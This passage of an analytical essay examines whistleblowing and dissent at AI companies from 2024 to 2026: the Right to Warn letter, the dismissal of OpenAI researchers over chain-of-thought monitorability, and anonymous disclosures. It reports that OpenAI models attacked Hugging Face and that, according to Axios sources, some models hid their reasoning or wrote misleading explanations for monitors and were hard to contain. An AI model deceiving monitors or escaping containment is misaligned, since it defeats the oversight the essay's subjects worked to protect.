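| Whistleblowing | OpenAI insiders, July 2024 | Restrictive agreements | SEC | Five senators wrote to OpenAI |
| Whistleblowing | Two OpenAI employees, months before July 2026 | Poor monitoring of models in testing | Executives | Executives said testing had to move fast |
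| Mostly whistleblowing | Anonymous insiders in 16 cases, 2025–2026 | Safety tests, child safety, military use and other topics | Journalists | Varied; one case led to a Senate investigation |
| Resignation and dissent | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Dangers of AI development | Social media | Colleagues at several companies spoke publicly |
| Petition | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Freedom to raise concerns | Open letter | Some companies changed their contracts |
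| Petition | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Slower AI development | Open letter | Two chief executives later backed the idea |
| Dissent with some whistleblowing | Over two dozen unnamed sources, November 2026 | Danger of unreleased models | Axios | Members of Congress called for oversight |
| Disputed | Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security at OpenAI | Board members | Dismissal |
| Disputed | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, 2026 | Ability to monitor AI reasoning | Colleagues, senior staff, outside safety groups | Dismissal |

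### OpenAI in 2024

The clearest whistleblowing case of 2024 concerned a single event, which made the claim easy to settle. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee reported it, according to a letter from Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

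Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to classify. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. In June Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive details from a planning document and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said that he had sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company had called the memo a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

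If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo was an internal report to people who could act on it, and he shared the document to ask for advice. The memo could count as whistleblowing even if OpenAI is right that he broke its confidentiality rules.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

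- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

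The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee may think a channel has failed when managers think they have considered the concern and rejected it. O'Brien's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* quoted Daniel Ziegler, an organiser of the letter and a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that companies had strong incentives to "barrel ahead without adequate caution". The letter was a petition for conditions under which employees could safely blow the whistle, although Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the group whistleblowers. Some signatories also made their own disclosures, as Daniel Kokotajlo did about OpenAI's exit agreements.

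According to AIWI, Anthropic later removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the press coverage of OpenAI's agreements a few weeks earlier. AIWI says that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, but also that the case's direct link to policy is unknown. The second claim is better supported.

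OpenAI insiders blew the whistle to a regulator in July 2024, when they filed a complaint with the SEC. Nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on it. After the complaint, senators asked Altman about the company's restrictive agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack

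In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a product policy executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Opposing a product internally is part of such an executive's job, and becomes whistleblowing only if she considers the plan immoral or illegitimate. The order of events doesn't show why she lost her job, since most product policy executives will have opposed some product before they leave.

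Another internal warning was closer to the situation of Helen, the engineer in the earlier example who found a flaw in a test environment. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cite the *New York Times*.

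The two employees used the channel that companies prefer, and reportedly received an answer about the schedule rather than about whether they were right. OpenAI later supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. In October it replayed the events leading up to the attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The test somewhat favours the system, because the engineers who built it already knew about the attack. Outsiders also don't know how many similar warnings OpenAI received about dangers that never materialised.

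OpenAI did not tell Congress about the warnings. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees. Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company had been open enough.

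### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a series of social media posts accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies had already publicly resigned in a single week that February.

Coxon's posts were mainly dissent, because the danger he described was already a subject of public debate. Colleagues at Anthropic saw them that way too. *The Irish Times*, republishing a *New York Times* article, quotes one who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." But Coxon also disclosed how worried some researchers were in private, which outsiders could not easily have known.

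Other employees then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI called on companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

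This resembles the bystander experiments in which people in a smoke-filled room were slower to raise the alarm when they saw others staying calm. But AI researchers already knew that their colleagues were worried, so they may have been waiting to see whether someone could say so publicly without being ridiculed. Speaking second was also safer. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed.

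It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack less than two weeks before he resigned, and it had alarmed him too. Researchers at several companies were already meeting to discuss what to do. Amodei may have begun his essay before he knew Coxon was leaving.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The dispute between OpenAI and these three safety researchers began with a technical question. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to monitor models this way. Wang and senior figures at several AI companies were among the co-authors.

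By summer 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one at OpenAI. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to Greenblatt.

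Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help study the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

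On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked several employees, including the three researchers, to unlock their personal phones, and found disappearing messages turned on in some of the chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same time.

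The two sides disagree about why.

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; the decision was not about raising safety concerns | Korbak believes it was because he had warned that AI was becoming harder to monitor |
| Confidential information | It suspected them of leaking details of model designs to an outside researcher | They never shared confidential information outside the company and were not the source for The Information |
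| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice |
| Contact with safety groups | Many researchers work with such groups, and the company supports this | Korbak's job required him to talk to METR; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI told her that she had opened the emails repeatedly; she says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
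| Explanation | Employment matters are generally private, and the investigation found more than the researchers have described | Nobody explained in writing what information they had mishandled |

In the statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders also said that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, that they had supported the three researchers' work and that they were "deeply sad" about the outcome. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's reply that the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni said OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

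Some of these claims are compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have used a messaging app that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect its model designs. Disappearing messages made it harder to check what the researchers had shared, and they also make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to journalists.

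The researchers' best argument is that the rules were unclear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR inquiry while Korbak was working on it. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Its published policy does not settle the matter, but its internal rules may be more precise.

An independent reviewer would need to compare the dismissed researchers with other employees to judge whether their safety work influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if it had also dismissed people who discussed similar material with outsiders on Signal but had not criticised its plans, and weak if it had kept them. The reviewer would also need to see the findings that OpenAI says go beyond the researchers' letter.

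The three may have been whistleblowers whether or not they broke the rules. By their own account, they raised concerns with people who could act on them, and the 1985 definition covers people whose job is to make such reports. To meet that definition, they would also need to have believed that making AI harder to monitor was immoral or illegitimate, not just unwise. If they passed secrets to a safety group, as OpenAI suspected, that could have been both misconduct and whistleblowing, though the American laws described earlier generally do not protect reports to non-profits.

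### The response from Congress and OpenAI

On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to bring in outside safety auditors, as it had promised, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed that an industry-wide commitment on monitoring was needed and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

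Whistleblower advocates note in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord's commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The advocates see the dismissals as a reason not to let AI companies police themselves. That conclusion is reasonable even if OpenAI acted fairly, because only OpenAI can see the evidence.

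On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

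The letter's signatories gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They could not compel it to answer, because committee majorities control subpoenas and Democrats were in the minority. Democrats will be in the majority from January 2027, having won the November elections.

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In mid-November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but on narrower terms than he had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

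One of the four, Apollo Research, said it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. An engineer who wants to report a danger without her manager finding out therefore can't safely go to Apollo. The assessors are a poor channel for whistleblowers, though they may still be good at testing models. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

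Anthropic made a different arrangement with METR, giving METR's staff access to its offices and internal systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees still may not tell METR about the kind of design that worried Korbak and Balesni, but they at least know what they may not discuss.

### Anonymous disclosures to journalists

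An employee can also try to avoid retaliation by hiding their identity. In AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, insiders did this by going to journalists. Six cases concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. They include these disclosures:

- OpenAI cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days (April 2025).
- Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children (August 2025).
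- More than 30 current and former workers at xAI said that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it (September 2025).
- Engineers at Anthropic were worried about Pentagon pressure to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (January 2026).

The Meta case had the clearest consequences. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. As with Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, reporters had a company document, so the public did not have to rely on an unnamed source.

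The Anthropic case fits the 1985 definition less well, because the definition requires a practice that the employer controls and the demand came from the Pentagon. The engineers would have been blowing the whistle on Anthropic only if it had agreed to something they considered wrong.

AIWI compares these 16 cases with six named ones spread over several years and concludes that anonymous reporting is "now far outpacing public disclosure". The comparison can't establish a trend, because AIWI chose which cases to publish. The number of cases per company doesn't measure misconduct either. OpenAI may appear most often because more journalists cover it or because its employees are more willing to talk.

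Anonymity is also less secure than it may seem. According to one of the 16 disclosures, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with internal records and find out which employees had access to that information.

An invented example shows how quickly this can narrow the search. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and an article draws on three documents, each opened by 5 per cent of them. The first document alone leaves 200 possible sources. If the readers of each document are otherwise unrelated, the expected number of innocent employees who opened all three is

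4,000 × 0.05³ = 0.5

so the source may be the only person who did. In practice, members of a team tend to open the same documents, which leaves more suspects. A source can reduce the risk by revealing only what many colleagues know, but this usually makes the disclosure less specific.

Some employees have spoken through researchers instead of journalists. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a study commissioned by the US government that reported significant safety concerns among staff at leading AI companies. Combining employees' answers in this way can protect individuals, but it means readers cannot check any single claim.

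### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The article relied on more than two dozen sources, who said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

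The claims about tests are whistleblowing if the sources thought it wrong to continue with such models. The companies could confirm or deny these claims. The opinion that nobody should release the models is dissent. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

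Axios's two dozen sources are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a single source would be, but their agreement adds less if they did not each see the evidence separately. If 20 of them had read the same message about one alarming test, their accounts would amount to a single observation. Axios also spoke to people outside the companies and did not say how many of its sources were employees.

Anonymity made it harder for Congress to follow up. Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. An employee who testified publicly would lose the protection of being one of many unnamed sources, though a committee could hear evidence in private.

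Anthropic had recently listed its shares on Nasdaq, which gave its employees the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but also a reason to worry about the share price. In premarket trading on the morning of the Axios article, the shares fell below their initial price for the first time. Employees who own shares may be less willing to speak if they think the article caused the fall, although the timing does not show that it did.

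### What changes when many people sign

A petition offers protection through numbers rather than secrecy. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier in 2026, and they credit Wang with coining "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development. That summer, Wang and staff at other companies signed a letter, apparently Pacing the Frontier, calling for an international effort to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

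A company can't easily dismiss 394 people who would be expensive to replace. If it would dismiss at most four of them, chosen at random, each signatory's risk is at most about 1 per cent. Daniel, in the earlier example, would lose 200 units if dismissed, so his expected loss from signing is at most about 2 units. He values the moral satisfaction of speaking up at 10 units, so he signs, even though one more name will hardly affect the outcome.

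In practice, a company would be more likely to choose organisers than names at random. Signatories also have to agree on a text, so a petition tends to contain general demands instead of details that only a few people know. Many AI employees also want something that no single company can deliver. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic feared that agreeing with each other to slow down would break competition law and cause them to fall behind Chinese companies.

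A petition is most powerful when its signatories can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023, 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The case is weak evidence of how a company would respond to safety concerns, because the signatories were supporting their chief executive, and many of them may have risked more by refusing to sign than by signing.

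Some employees have tried to build lasting organisations. In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people thinking of resigning to consider the leverage they would have if they stayed. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that internal criticism works partly because companies fear losing the staff they need. This fits the power theory behind the 1985 model, but Wiblin is arguing for more activism and does not count the times it failed.

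### Surveys of AI workers

The cases above can't show how many AI employees saw something wrong and said nothing. An October 2026 survey that seemed to supply a figure, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent feared losing equity.

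The 82 per cent figure is weak evidence. It comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, and we could not establish how the agency found its respondents, how many there were or whether they worked at frontier developers. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82 per cent would include a worker who had let an exaggerated sales claim pass.

Even with a good sample, the figure would not show how often people stay silent. An engineer who raised 19 concerns and kept quiet about one would count as silent, as would someone who said nothing in the meeting but told the head of safety afterwards. The federal surveys' figures are much more informative because the surveys asked observers whether they had reported a particular activity.

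AIWI is running a more relevant survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. AIWI has not released results yet but plans to publish a report.

The survey has to verify that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. AIWI intends to do this by recruiting through selected routes, asking questions that only insiders could answer and removing inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could discourage the most cautious employees. Participation is voluntary, so people with strong concerns may be overrepresented. The results could show which obstacles employees face, but not what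 share of all observers stay silent.
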